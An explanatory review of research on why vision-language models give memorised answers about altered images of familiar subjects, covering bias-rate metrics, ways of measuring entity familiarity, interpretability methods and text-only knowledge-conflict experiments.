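# Entity familiarity and memorised answers about altered images in vision-language models

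## Altered images, memorised answers and how familiarity is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that answers questions about images in text. These models handle ordinary photographs well, but when someone alters a well-known subject, they often give the answer that fits the unaltered version. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, edited pictures of Adidas shoes so that the logo had four stripes instead of three, and asked five leading models of the time to count the stripes. The models often answered "three", although all five had named the unedited logo and counted its stripes correctly. Across the whole test, which also included animals, flags and game boards, about three quarters of the answers matched the usual number instead of the number in the picture. On the altered animals, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*,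 still found accuracy near zero for three small open models, two of them from 2026.

A subject's fame may make memorised answers more likely. The Adidas logo appears in many texts and photographs, so a model has had many chances to learn that it has three stripes. It has had far fewer chances to learn the same about an obscure brand's three-striped logo. If models misreport altered versions of the famous logo more often than those of the obscure one, and the drawings are otherwise alike, then recognising the subject probably helps to bring out the stored fact. If they misreport both equally often, the problem may be in counting or in seeing small differences. Deciding between these explanations requires a way to separate memorised answers from other mistakes and a way to measure how well a model knows a subject.

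### From picture to answer

Most VLMs join three parts, which Li and colleagues set out as a chain. The first is a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch of the picture. The second is a projector, a light network that converts each of these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, the encoder's vectors have 1,152 numbers and the projector turns them into vectors of 896. The converted vectors are the visual tokens. The third part is an ordinary language model, which receives the visual tokens together with the words of the question and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In symbols, for an image V, an encoder E and a projector P, it computes

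p(next token | P(E(V)), text so far).

For the four-striped shoe, the patches that cover the logo become visual tokens, followed by the question about stripes. The language model then assigns a probability to "three", "four" and everything else it could write. It can do this without counting the stripes. The extra stripe influences the probabilities, but so do the shoe, the shape of the logo and the brand. These may favour "three", because developers train the language model on far more text than paired images and captions. Some developers instead train one model on text and images together from the start, and the division into three parts only approximately describes such models.

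An entity is a particular thing with a name and facts attached to it, such as a brand, a building, a person or an animal species. Parametric knowledge is what a model stored in its weights during training, as opposed to what the prompt or image supplies. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a study of factual recall in text, treats each fact as a triple of subject, relationship and object. In the Adidas example, the triple would be (Adidas logo, number of stripes, three). The memorised answer is the one that parametric knowledge supplies, in this case "three". A counterfactual image shows a known subject with one feature changed so that this answer is false. Prior override occurs when the model gives the memorised answer anyway.

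The term "prior override" describes an outcome without specifying its cause. It also covers only one direction of failure. Li and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure. They show a model a watermelon with a red rind and instruct it to ignore the image and state the usual colour, but it still answers "red".

### Accuracy and bias rate

Vo and colleagues compare each answer with two numbers, the true count in the altered picture and a "biased" answer that they fix beforehand from common knowledge. This gives two scores:

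Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers on counterfactual images

Bias rate = answers equal to the memorised answer ÷ all answers on counterfactual images

Because the edit makes the memorised answer false, each answer is either correct, the memorised one, or some other error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about logos edited to have four stripes instead of three, of which 15 are "four", 75 are "three" and 10 are something else. A second model also answers "four" 15 times, but it answers "three" only 20 times and spreads the other 65 answers over two, five, six and other numbers. Both models are 15% accurate, but the memorised answer makes up 88% of the first model's errors and only 24% of the second's, so the second looks much more like a model that cannot count stripes.

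| Invented example | Correct | Memorised | Other | Accuracy | Bias rate | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 15 | 75 | 10 | 15% | 75% | 83% |
| Second model | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15% | 20% | 57% |

The last column shows the memorization ratio, a related score from text-only research. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) adapts it from earlier work on context-memory conflicts, in which a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. The ratio divides the number of times the model keeps its original answer by the number of times it gives either that answer or the one in the passage. It leaves out other errors, which is why the second model scores 57% on it and only 20% on the bias rate. Figures from text and image experiments are therefore not directly comparable, even where both seem to report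 how often a model gives a memorised answer.

A high bias rate does not prove override, because miscounting can produce the same answers. Most of these edits add or remove a single element, so the memorised answer differs from the correct count by only one, and a model that tends to miss one of several closely spaced stripes will also answer "three". Vo and colleagues claim only that the bias rate "partially" reveals when errors come from bias and not from an inability to count. A useful baseline would be the same four stripes with no brand around them. If the first model above answered "three" for 30 out of 100 such pictures, about 45 of its 75 memorised answers could be attributed to the brand. That difference would show an effect of the Adidas logo and its surroundings, but not that familiarity caused it. Testing familiarity requires a second, less familiar logo with the same stripes at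 the same size.

The same benchmark also includes grids that the researchers invented, where the answer counted as "biased" is the one that fits the pattern of the surrounding cells. A model that gives this answer is following the pattern in the image, not recalling a fact about an entity. Any average over the whole benchmark therefore mixes pattern-following with recall.

### Popularity and familiarity

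An entity's popularity is how often it appears in the world's text and images, while its familiarity is how much a given model has learned about it. Popular entities tend to be more familiar, but the link is loose and varies by model. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the correlation between an entity's popularity and correct answers about it was roughly 0.4 for the GPT-3 version that showed it most strongly and about 0.1 for a much smaller model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, on the same questions.

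That study measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Counting mentions in the training text instead would have meant linking names to entities across billions of words, and for models such as GPT-3 the developer had not released the text. Page views are easy to collect for any entity with an article, but they measure how often people look up the entity, not how often a particular fact about it appears in the training data. Heavy traffic to the Adidas article, for example, is weak evidence of how often the training data shows or mentions the number of stripes in the logo. The study also found that accuracy depends on the type of fact as well as on the entity. EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, uses counts of Wikipedia hyperlinks, which have much the same limits.

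Corpus frequency is a closer measure of what the model was trained on. Du and colleagues used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and counted how often an entity and its answer occur within 50 words of each other. This ties the count to a fact as well as a name. For the Adidas logo, it would be the number of times "Adidas" appears near "three". The counts are noisy, however. The researchers searched about a third of the corpus and had to discard about 200 entities whose names are also common English words, which cut the number of co-occurrences by a quarter. A passage can also contain both terms without stating the fact, as when "Adidas" and "three" appear in a sentence about quarterly results.

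When the training text is private, researchers can use a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) instead. Du and colleagues used one called YAGO and counted the objects linked to an entity by a given relation. This count is exact and easy to obtain. It suits relations that can have many objects, such as the alumni of a university, but is nearly useless for facts with a single value, such as the number of stripes on a logo, because the count is one whether the logo is famous or obscure.

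A blunter approach compares real names with invented ones. For each of 122 relations, Du and colleagues took 50 real entities from YAGO and had GPT-4 make up 50 more of the same class, so a set might include both the singer Adele and a non-existent Udo König. They filtered out invented names that appeared in the training data. The model should not know the invented entities, but it may also hardly know some of the real ones, and the method does not distinguish degrees of familiarity. With images, an invented logo has no memorised answer, though it does provide a baseline for miscounting. Its bias rate has no obvious meaning unless the researcher picks a stand-in for the memorised answer, such as the number of stripes before the edit.

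All of these measures are indirect, and the alternative is to test the model. Vo and colleagues showed five models 66 unaltered images and, for most of them, asked what the subject was and how many of the relevant parts it had. Every model answered every question correctly. This rules out the objection that the models did not know the subjects, but the results cannot rank subjects by familiarity because every subject scored 100%. The paper describes its seven topics as being in order of "decreasing popularity" but reports no measurement of popularity. A correct count also doesn't show that a model remembered the number, since it can get three stripes right on an ordinary Adidas logo by looking. Asking how many stripes the logo has, without showing a picture, would test the stored fact separately.

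*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) closes that gap for colour. The model sees an altered image, such as a blue strawberry, and is asked what colour the object is in the image and what colour it usually is. The paper keeps only the items for which the model answers both questions correctly, so for each one the model demonstrably has the stored fact and can report the altered colour. However, this filter removes every prior override, meaning every case in which the model gives the usual colour when asked what it sees.

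Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) use the most elaborate check in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, and apply it to each model separately. They ask whether the picture shows the true entity, then ask the same about three wrong names of the same kind, such as other mammals for a mammal. The model passes if it answers yes to the true name and no to the other three, which random guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. If it passes but then gets a factual question wrong, they repeat the question with the name in it ("What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "this actor"). A correct answer now means that the model had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture. If the answer is wrong again, they count the fact as unknown to the model. The yes/no format makes grading easy, but it probably makes recognition look better than it is. Agreeing to a name is easier than producing one,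 and a randomly drawn alternative may look nothing like the animal in the picture.

For images, familiarity has at least two components: whether the model can identify the pictured entity, and whether it has learned the fact being asked about. A model may fail to recognise a photograph of an entity that is highly familiar by every text-based measure. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four models that reason at length before answering, using 1,257 questions about pictured entities, and attributed most of their errors to mistaking the entity for another one. When the researchers supplied the entity's name, the models answered most of those questions correctly.

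One reason is that text frequency and image frequency can differ. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched several large collections of captioned images for 4,029 concepts, using a word index for the captions and an automatic tagger for the images. Depending on the collection, the caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs. One collection, CC-3M, has no proper nouns in its captions by design, so a count of "Adidas" there would be zero however many of its images showed the shoes. These percentages don't show which entities are common in text but rare in images, and they concern data for image-caption matchers such as CLIP and for image generators. The language model inside a VLM has also read a great deal of text with no images attached, which can only widen the difference. None of the page-view, text-corpus or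 graph measures above captures how often a model has seen an entity.

### Looking inside the model

Some of the evidence comes from the model's internal activity rather than its answers. The language model in a VLM is a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps one vector for each token position and adds to it layer by layer. Within each layer, attention heads move information between positions, for example from the visual tokens of the logo to the last word of the question, where the answer begins. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately, and many researchers think it supplies a large share of the stored facts. If they are right, attention would carry "this is the Adidas logo" to a later position, and an MLP would add "three stripes" there.

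Researchers can test a claim like this by ablation, which means removing an internal activation, for instance by setting the output of one attention head to zero, and seeing how the answer changes. If removing a head changes the memorised answer "three" to "four", that head was contributing to the memorised answer. If the model starts to write nonsense, the ablation has damaged it more generally, and the result is weak evidence for the claim.

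Patching is gentler. The researcher runs the model twice, say on four plain stripes and on the four-striped Adidas logo, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. Suppose that copying the vector at the last position after layer 20 turns "three" into "four", while copying it after layer 5 changes nothing. Then what separates the two answers reaches that position somewhere between the two layers. Li and colleagues use this method to find the layers that settle whether a model follows the image or its stored knowledge, and then narrow the swap to a single direction u of unit length. With h for the original vector and s for the one from the other run, they replace h by

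h − (u·h)u + (u·s)u,

which changes the component along u and leaves the rest of the vector as it was. They can also set that component to a fixed value with no second run, a technique known as steering.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, without changing the model, to predict some property, such as whether the animal in the picture has four legs or five. If the probe predicts the property accurately, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it in its answer.

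## Three accounts of how recognition could produce a memorised answer

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a language model has to combine the name "Beats Music" with the relation "is owned by". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two text-only models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, do this. Later work on recall, including work on pictures, builds on this description. It suggests at least three ways recognising a logo could lead a model to answer "three".

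### How text-only models recall a fact

For each model, Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They found that recall begins at the last token of the subject's name. There, the early-layer MLPs add information about the subject to that token's vector, which the researchers call enrichment. To measure it, they listed the 50 tokens that the vector most favoured and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Setting the early MLP outputs to zero cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

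Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position in the sentence. Attention heads in higher layers then extract the requested attribute from the enriched vector. Blocking attention from the last position to the name in those layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th in the enriched vector on average, so the heads do more than copy the vector's top entry. If this process applies to the Adidas logo, the brand's vector would favour many things connected with Adidas, and the heads would extract "three" when the question is about stripes.

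This describes only successful recall, because the study kept only correct completions and so left out names the model didn't know. None of the sentences came with a picture or passage that contradicted the stored fact. Extraction by attention also doesn't cover every case, since in nearly a third of the sentences the answer did not rank first at any attention layer.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that several kinds of attention head contribute to the answer and that the model sums their contributions. Subject heads attend to the name and mostly extract the right attribute. Relation heads attend to the relation and don't favour the right attribute for that subject. With "plays the sport of", for example, they would raise the probability of sports in general. If VLMs work the same way, the words "how many stripes" may favour small numbers such as three, whatever logo is in the picture.

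### The gate, strength and evidence accounts

In the gate account, recognition switches recall on. Once the model identifies the logo as Adidas, enrichment and extraction supply "three" as strongly as they would supply the stripe count of any other recognised brand. Popularity matters only because the model is more likely to recognise a popular logo. Text-only work offers a possible mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found internal directions that separate known from unknown names, and the "unknown" direction suppresses the heads that extract attributes.

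In the strength account, recognition still comes first, but models also store facts about popular entities more strongly. A model might recognise both Adidas and a small sports brand and know both stripe counts, yet have a stronger memory of the Adidas count. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) provides some support for this in text. It compared two sets of questions and found that six models had stronger memory for the set about more commonly discussed subjects. The paper suggests that those subjects appeared more often in the models' training data, though the two sets may also differ in other ways.

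But more exposure does not always strengthen a stored fact. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks what a model learns during training, found better recall of frequent facts overall. However, the model also forgot some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times (−5.2%) and learned some whose subject and answer had appeared together ten times or fewer (+8%). *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the effect of topic frequency on the choice between stored and supplied facts varies across models. The strength account is plausible in general but needs testing for each model.

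In the evidence account, the memorised answer results from a weak visual signal. The fourth stripe is thin and looks like the other three, so the model has little evidence that it is there and relies on the stored fact. The entity has to be familiar enough for the model to have learned the fact, but any further fame makes no difference.

This account has two versions. In the first, the detail is lost before the language model can use it. Li and colleagues call this perception failure and note that vision encoders tend to discard fine textures and small objects. This explanation looks unlikely for larger changes. When Li and colleagues redrew altered animals using only the vectors at the image positions in the last layer, the drawings showed the altered number of legs in at least 93% of cases for each of three models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian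 and colleagues, 2026) examines altered colours in ten models. In most of them, the internal trace of the new colour was about as strong when the model favoured the usual colour as when it favoured the one in the image.

In the second version, the detail is present but the model makes too little use of it. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary picture and one with an altered count, such as a rabbit with four ears. In the two models whose attention it measured, the counted parts received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Strengthening that attention in 14 models raised accuracy on the altered images by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. Too little attention to the counted parts may therefore explain some memorised answers,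 but strengthening it did not correct most of them.

### A worked example

A simple formula helps to separate the accounts. It is an illustration, not a law that anyone has measured:

P(memorised answer) = r × k × w

Here r is the chance that the model recognises the logo, and k is the chance that it recalls the stripe count once it has recognised the logo. The last term, w, is the chance that it then answers with the recalled number instead of the one in the picture. Suppose that a model answers "three" for 68% of altered pictures of a famous logo and 29% of altered pictures of an obscure one. The gate and strength accounts can both produce these figures:

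| Invented example | r | k | w | Bias rate, all pictures | Bias rate, recognised and recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous logo, either account | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 68% | 80% |
| Obscure logo, gate account | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 29% | 80% |
| Obscure logo, strength account | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 29% | 50% |

To distinguish the two accounts, the researcher has to keep only the cases in which the model recognises the logo and recalls its stripe count, because the bias rate over all pictures is not enough. This sets r and k to 1 and leaves only w. The gate account then predicts a bias rate of 80% for both logos, so popularity has no remaining effect. The strength account predicts 80% for the famous logo and 50% for the obscure one.

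Checking recognition alone would not be enough, because k can be low. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo and colleagues asked four models about pictured celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The models failed the recognition test on 9% to 23% of the questions, and none answered more than 35% correctly, so no model can have correctly answered more than about 45% of the questions about entities it recognised. The researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image, so the rest were probably harder than a question about the Adidas stripes. They also warn that a model may pass the recognition test for an entity but represent it too coarsely to answer a factual question about it.

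Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, applied both filters. They kept only items for which the model could identify the entity and recall the fact, then gave it a sentence that contradicted the fact. For pictured buildings, Gemma-3-12B still gave the stored answer 83% of the time when asked for the country, but never when asked for the architect. Ministral-3-8B gave it 99% of the time for the country and 60% for the architect. So w varies greatly between models and types of fact, even when r and k are close to 1. Paraselli and colleagues attribute the stronger influence of stored facts for pictured entities to the model recognising those entities late in its processing. However, they did not compare famous with obscure entities, and they contradicted the fact with a sentence rather than an altered picture.

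Filtering also narrows the difference in familiarity that the experiment is meant to study, because an obscure logo that passes both tests is one of the better-known obscure logos, at least to that model. A popularity effect that survives filtering is evidence for the strength account, but if none survives, the remaining logos may have been too similar in familiarity.

The formula also leaves out every other route to "three", such as miscounting or guessing. If these produce "three" with probability g whenever recall does not, the bias rate becomes

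r × k × w + (1 − r × k × w) × g.

When g is 0.3, the rates in the example rise to 78% and 50%, and the gap between the logos shrinks from 40 points to 28. A hard counting task can therefore make a real familiarity effect look smaller than it is.

### Entity facts and category facts

The number of stripes on an Adidas logo is an entity fact, because the model has to know that particular brand to recall it. The number of legs on a bird is a category fact, because a model that has no knowledge of a particular species of finch can still recognise it as a bird and recall "two". For a bird with an extra leg, r is the chance that the model recognises it as a bird, which is close to 1 for common and rare species alike. Neither the gate account nor the strength account predicts much difference between a famous bird and an obscure one, since the model recalls the same fact for each.

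Most questions in *CounterCount* are about category facts. Only 158 of its 554 pairs come from groups of individually named things (flags, logos, currency symbols, landmarks and fictional characters), out of 17 groups in total. Even some of the questions in those groups are about category facts, such as how many eyes Hello Kitty has.

Two of the experiments by Alzahrani and colleagues fit this reading. When they replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy and bias hardly changed. The picture still showed a parrot, so this result rules out only the idea that the name in the question triggers the memorised answer. They also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which lowered the bias rate by 4.8 points and suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the errors. The researchers point out that the parts left sharp often reveal the subject, as when the shape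 of a leg suggests a bird. A model that sees such a leg can recall that birds have two, even though it may not be able to identify the parrot.

The division is not always clear, because a model can guess at entity facts too. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) reviews evidence that text models complete some facts correctly from shallow cues, such as words shared by the question and the answer, without having memorised them. A VLM that doesn't recognise an obscure sports brand might likewise say its shoe has three stripes because striped sports shoes often do. An experimenter could avoid this by choosing entities that break the rule for their category. For example, the flag of the Isle of Man shows three joined legs. If someone adds a fourth, the answer "three" suggests that the model knows the flag, while "two" suggests it knows only that people have two legs.

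### Confounds

Even with entity facts, a difference in w between two logos may have nothing to do with how well the model knows them. Let m be the model's support for the recalled number and e its support for the number in the picture, measured as the scores (logits) that it turns into probabilities. If these are the only two candidates,

w = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(e − m)).

The famous logo's w of 0.80 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 for the recalled number, and a w of 0.50 corresponds to a tie. The obscure logo could reach 0.50 because its stored fact is weaker, as the strength account proposes, or because its stripes are easier to see. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the final gap between the two scores was a far better predictor of how models resolved the conflict than the strength of the internal trace was (correlations of 0.85 and 0.20). But the final gap is very nearly the answer,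 and measuring it does not show whether m or e produced it.

The size of the altered part affects e directly. An extra stripe on a small shoe in a street scene covers fewer patches than the same stripe on a logo that fills the frame. If photographs of famous brands tend to show the whole shoe while pictures of obscure brands show only the logo, the famous brands will have a higher bias rate because of how their images are laid out.

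The number of elements matters too. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The bias rate was also 64–67% when the edit removed parts, but 22–36% when it added them. Comparing a famous logo that has lost a stripe with an obscure one that has gained a stripe would therefore probably show a large "familiarity" effect even if familiarity had no effect.

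Poor image quality can raise or lower the bias rate. It makes the altered detail harder to see, which lowers e and favours the memorised answer. But it can also stop the model from recognising the entity, which lowers r and makes the memorised answer less likely. In edited images, the image generator may also draw a famous logo accurately and an obscure one badly. The model might then fail to recognise the obscure logo even if it knows the brand.

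The last confound is how uniform the attribute is in the training data. Insects have six legs in nearly every description, whereas cottages may have one chimney, two or none. A cottage can be as familiar as a beetle and still have no fixed number for a model to store. This may help explain why Alzahrani and colleagues found a bias rate of 73% for bugs and 9% for housing. Bugs also tend to have more parts to count, and thinner ones, so uniformity or the number or size of the parts could produce the same difference without any effect of familiarity.

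## Text-only experiments on popular and obscure entities

A researcher can contradict a fact the model has memorised with a single sentence of text. For example, the model reads "The capital of Poland is London", then has to name the capital of Poland. The memorised answer is "Warsaw". Repeating the test with a country that the training data mentions less often shows whether popularity affects the model's answer. Experiments like this are the main reason to expect more memorised answers for famous logos than for obscure ones. Most of these experiments used models released before 2024, and the results for newer models are mixed.

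### Recall without a conflict

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 types of fact, such as who directed a film. The prompts contain nothing that contradicts the memorised answer, so PopQA measures only whether a model can recall a fact. The best GPT-3 version answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Size made little difference on those 4,000, where two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects.

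A few types of fact showed no such trend. When asked which country something was in, models did well however obscure the subject was, and the researchers think the models often guessed from clues in the name.

The researchers also gave the models a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph with each question. This improved accuracy overall, but it could lower the accuracy of large models on popular entities, because a misleading paragraph sometimes led a model to answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly without it. PopQA is therefore good evidence that models have memorised more answers about popular entities, but not that they always give those answers when the text they are shown is misleading.

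### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created the conflict by editing passages. For example, when the question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, they replaced every "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan" and checked whether the model still answered "Germany". They fine-tuned T5 models to answer questions from passages, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly before the edit. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, while one fine-tuned on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

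Much of this memory came from fine-tuning. For one model, the memorization ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared during fine-tuning and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. Adding edited passages to the fine-tuning data cut the 27% to 2%. How often the model gave memorised answers therefore depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it to use passages, as well as on what it remembered.

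Longpre and colleagues varied only the popularity of the replacement answer. They sorted people into five bands by Wikipedia page views and inserted a name from each band into the same passage. The more popular the inserted person, the more often the model gave that name as its answer, at least on questions close to its fine-tuning data. This doesn't show whether models are less likely to give the inserted answer when the question is about a popular subject, which is the comparison that matters for logos.

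How researchers write the contradiction also has a large effect. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, point out that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage supporting the original answer. In their example, the edited sentence calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, on PopQA and a second set of questions. They asked each question without a passage and kept only the answers that the model repeated when shown its own supporting text. This left between 3,787 and 9,544 PopQA questions per model.

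The models tended to keep their answers when the researchers only swapped the name, but they mostly accepted the false answer when ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting it. In one passage, ChatGPT claimed that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a government website and a royal palace there. When the models saw one passage supporting their own answer and another opposing it, they tended to return to their own. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also attributes the difference between the earlier and later findings to the quality of the evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly found that models rely more on stored knowledge when the passage is less plausible.

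An altered photograph is more like the swapped name than the rewritten passage. The fourth stripe contradicts the stored fact, but the shoe, the shape of the logo and any lettering still match Adidas. If models treat images as they treat text, they should tend to give the memorised answer for any brand they recognise, whether famous or not.

Models keep their memorised answers less often in more realistic settings. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) studied a model trained with several passages per question and found memorization ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) used real documents instead of edited ones and found that models rarely kept a stored answer that the document contradicted. However, what a model had stored affected how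 well it answered when given the document. Because the rate varies so much with the format, a comparison between popular and obscure entities is useful only if it uses the same kind of contradiction for both.

### Capitals of frequent and rare countries

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others. This gave 62,992 prompts that stated a false capital, such as "capital of Poland is London". They therefore tested frequently and rarely mentioned countries with almost the same false capitals in the same sentence. They counted how often each country's name appeared in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models, and sorted the countries into ten groups by frequency.

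The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models gave its real capital. Larger models gave this memorised answer more often overall, and the increase spread from the most frequent countries to rarer ones as models grew. Across all prompts, Pythia-1.4B gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the one stated in the prompt 26% of the time.

Models were also less likely to accept a frequently mentioned false capital, such as Beijing, than a rarely mentioned one, such as Palikir. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite for names of people. The two experiments used different models, prompts and types of fact, so the difference could have many causes. One possibility is that a model strongly associates Beijing with China, which makes the claim that it is the capital of Poland easier to reject.

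Yu and colleagues also found an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that pushed the model towards the memorised capital. When they multiplied its value vector by −0.7, memorised answers fell from 43% to 4% and answers from the sentence rose to 86%. The effect of a country's frequency also disappeared. This may be because frequent countries send a stronger signal through that head, or because, with only 4% of answers still memorised, there was little room for countries to differ. The head mostly promoted geographical words, and the same change did not work on a broader set of facts.

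*Memory vs. Context?* repeated the experiment on 31 models, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. The training data for many of these models is not public, so the researchers estimated each country's frequency from a general word-frequency list. They counted a model as supporting the original finding if the rank correlation between frequency and memorised answers was at least 0.3 and the model's rate of memorised answers was at least five percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen models met both conditions, seven showed weaker signs of the effect, and seven showed no clear effect or a slight reversal.

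| Memorised answers | Rarest tenth of countries | Fifth tenth | Most frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 11% | 38% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2% | 6% | 66% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct-14B | 63% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 13% | 9% |

Pythia-12B may not have memorised the capitals of some rare countries, but that can explain only part of the rise for this model. Without a contradicting sentence, Pythia-12B and the other models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named at least 85% of capitals correctly, so Pythia-12B missed at most 15%. Even if all the missed capitals were in the less frequent half, the model would have given the memorised answer only about 32% of the time for the remaining countries in that half, compared with 65% in the more frequent half. Frequency therefore seems to affect which answer the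 model gives even when it has memorised the capital, as the strength account predicts. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and a test that excluded the capitals each model missed would be more reliable.

The paper offers two possible explanations for why the Qwen3 results are exceptions. These models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so even rare countries may appear often enough in their training data for frequency to stop mattering. Alternatively, the word-frequency list may not reflect their training data well.

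A third possibility, at least for Qwen3-14B, is that memorised answers were too rare to reveal a difference between countries. With the standard question, the model almost never gave the memorised capital for any country, but with the wording "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it did so 95% of the time. The frequency comparison used only the standard question, so it can't show whether a difference would appear with a wording that produced an intermediate rate. This does not explain the result for Qwen3-Base-14B, which gave the memorised answer 21% to 32% of the time in every group but no more often for frequent countries.

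Training after pretraining can also change how often a model gives memorised answers. On questions about capitals, the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave them 41 points more often than their base versions, on average, while the post-trained Qwen3 models gave them 10 points less often than theirs. The countries were equally popular in both cases. A VLM has usually been trained further on images and instructions, so results for its underlying language model may not carry over.

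### Persuasion and susceptibility

The experiments above record which answer the model gives. Du and colleagues instead measure how far a context changes the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score of a context c, for a question q about an entity, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without that context:

persuasion(c) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln[p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)],

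where the sum runs over every possible answer a. The score is zero if the context changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. Its unit is the nat, which is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The susceptibility score of the entity, for that question, is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

susceptibility = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c).

Suppose that a model is asked how many stripes a logo has and considers only "three" and "four". It sees one of two equally likely sentences, which claim that the logo has four stripes or three. For an obscure logo, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 without a sentence, but the claim of four stripes lowers "three" to 0.1 and raises "four" to 0.9. The persuasion score is then

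0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats.

| Invented example | Famous logo | Obscure logo |
|---|---|---|
| P("three") with no sentence | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| P("three") after the claim of four stripes | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| P("three") after the claim of three stripes | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Persuasion score of the claim of four stripes | 0.029 | 0.368 |
| Persuasion score of the claim of three stripes | 0.051 | 0.368 |
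| Susceptibility | 0.040 | 0.368 |

In both columns, the probability without a sentence is the average of the two probabilities with one. When this holds, susceptibility matches Du and colleagues' definition of it as the mutual information between the context and the answer. Mutual information is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

The obscure logo is about nine times as susceptible as the famous one, but this ratio does not translate directly into a bias rate. The persuasion score counts movement in either direction, so for the famous logo, the sentence that agrees with the model has a higher score than the one that contradicts it. A small movement can also change the answer. If a sentence lowered the probability of "three" from 0.55 to 0.45, the model would switch to "four", yet the persuasion score would be only 0.020. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen,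 Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of direction with a later score that measures how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target.

Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each of the 122 relations, they compared the 50 real and 50 invented entities on 600 contexts. They asked open questions ("What is the capital of Slovenia?") and closed ones ("Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?"). Some contexts stated an answer plainly, others added a word such as "definitely", and the rest denied the answer.

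For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were closed. The researchers suspect that the model had no strong prior about the real entities in the remaining relations. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference for any relation.

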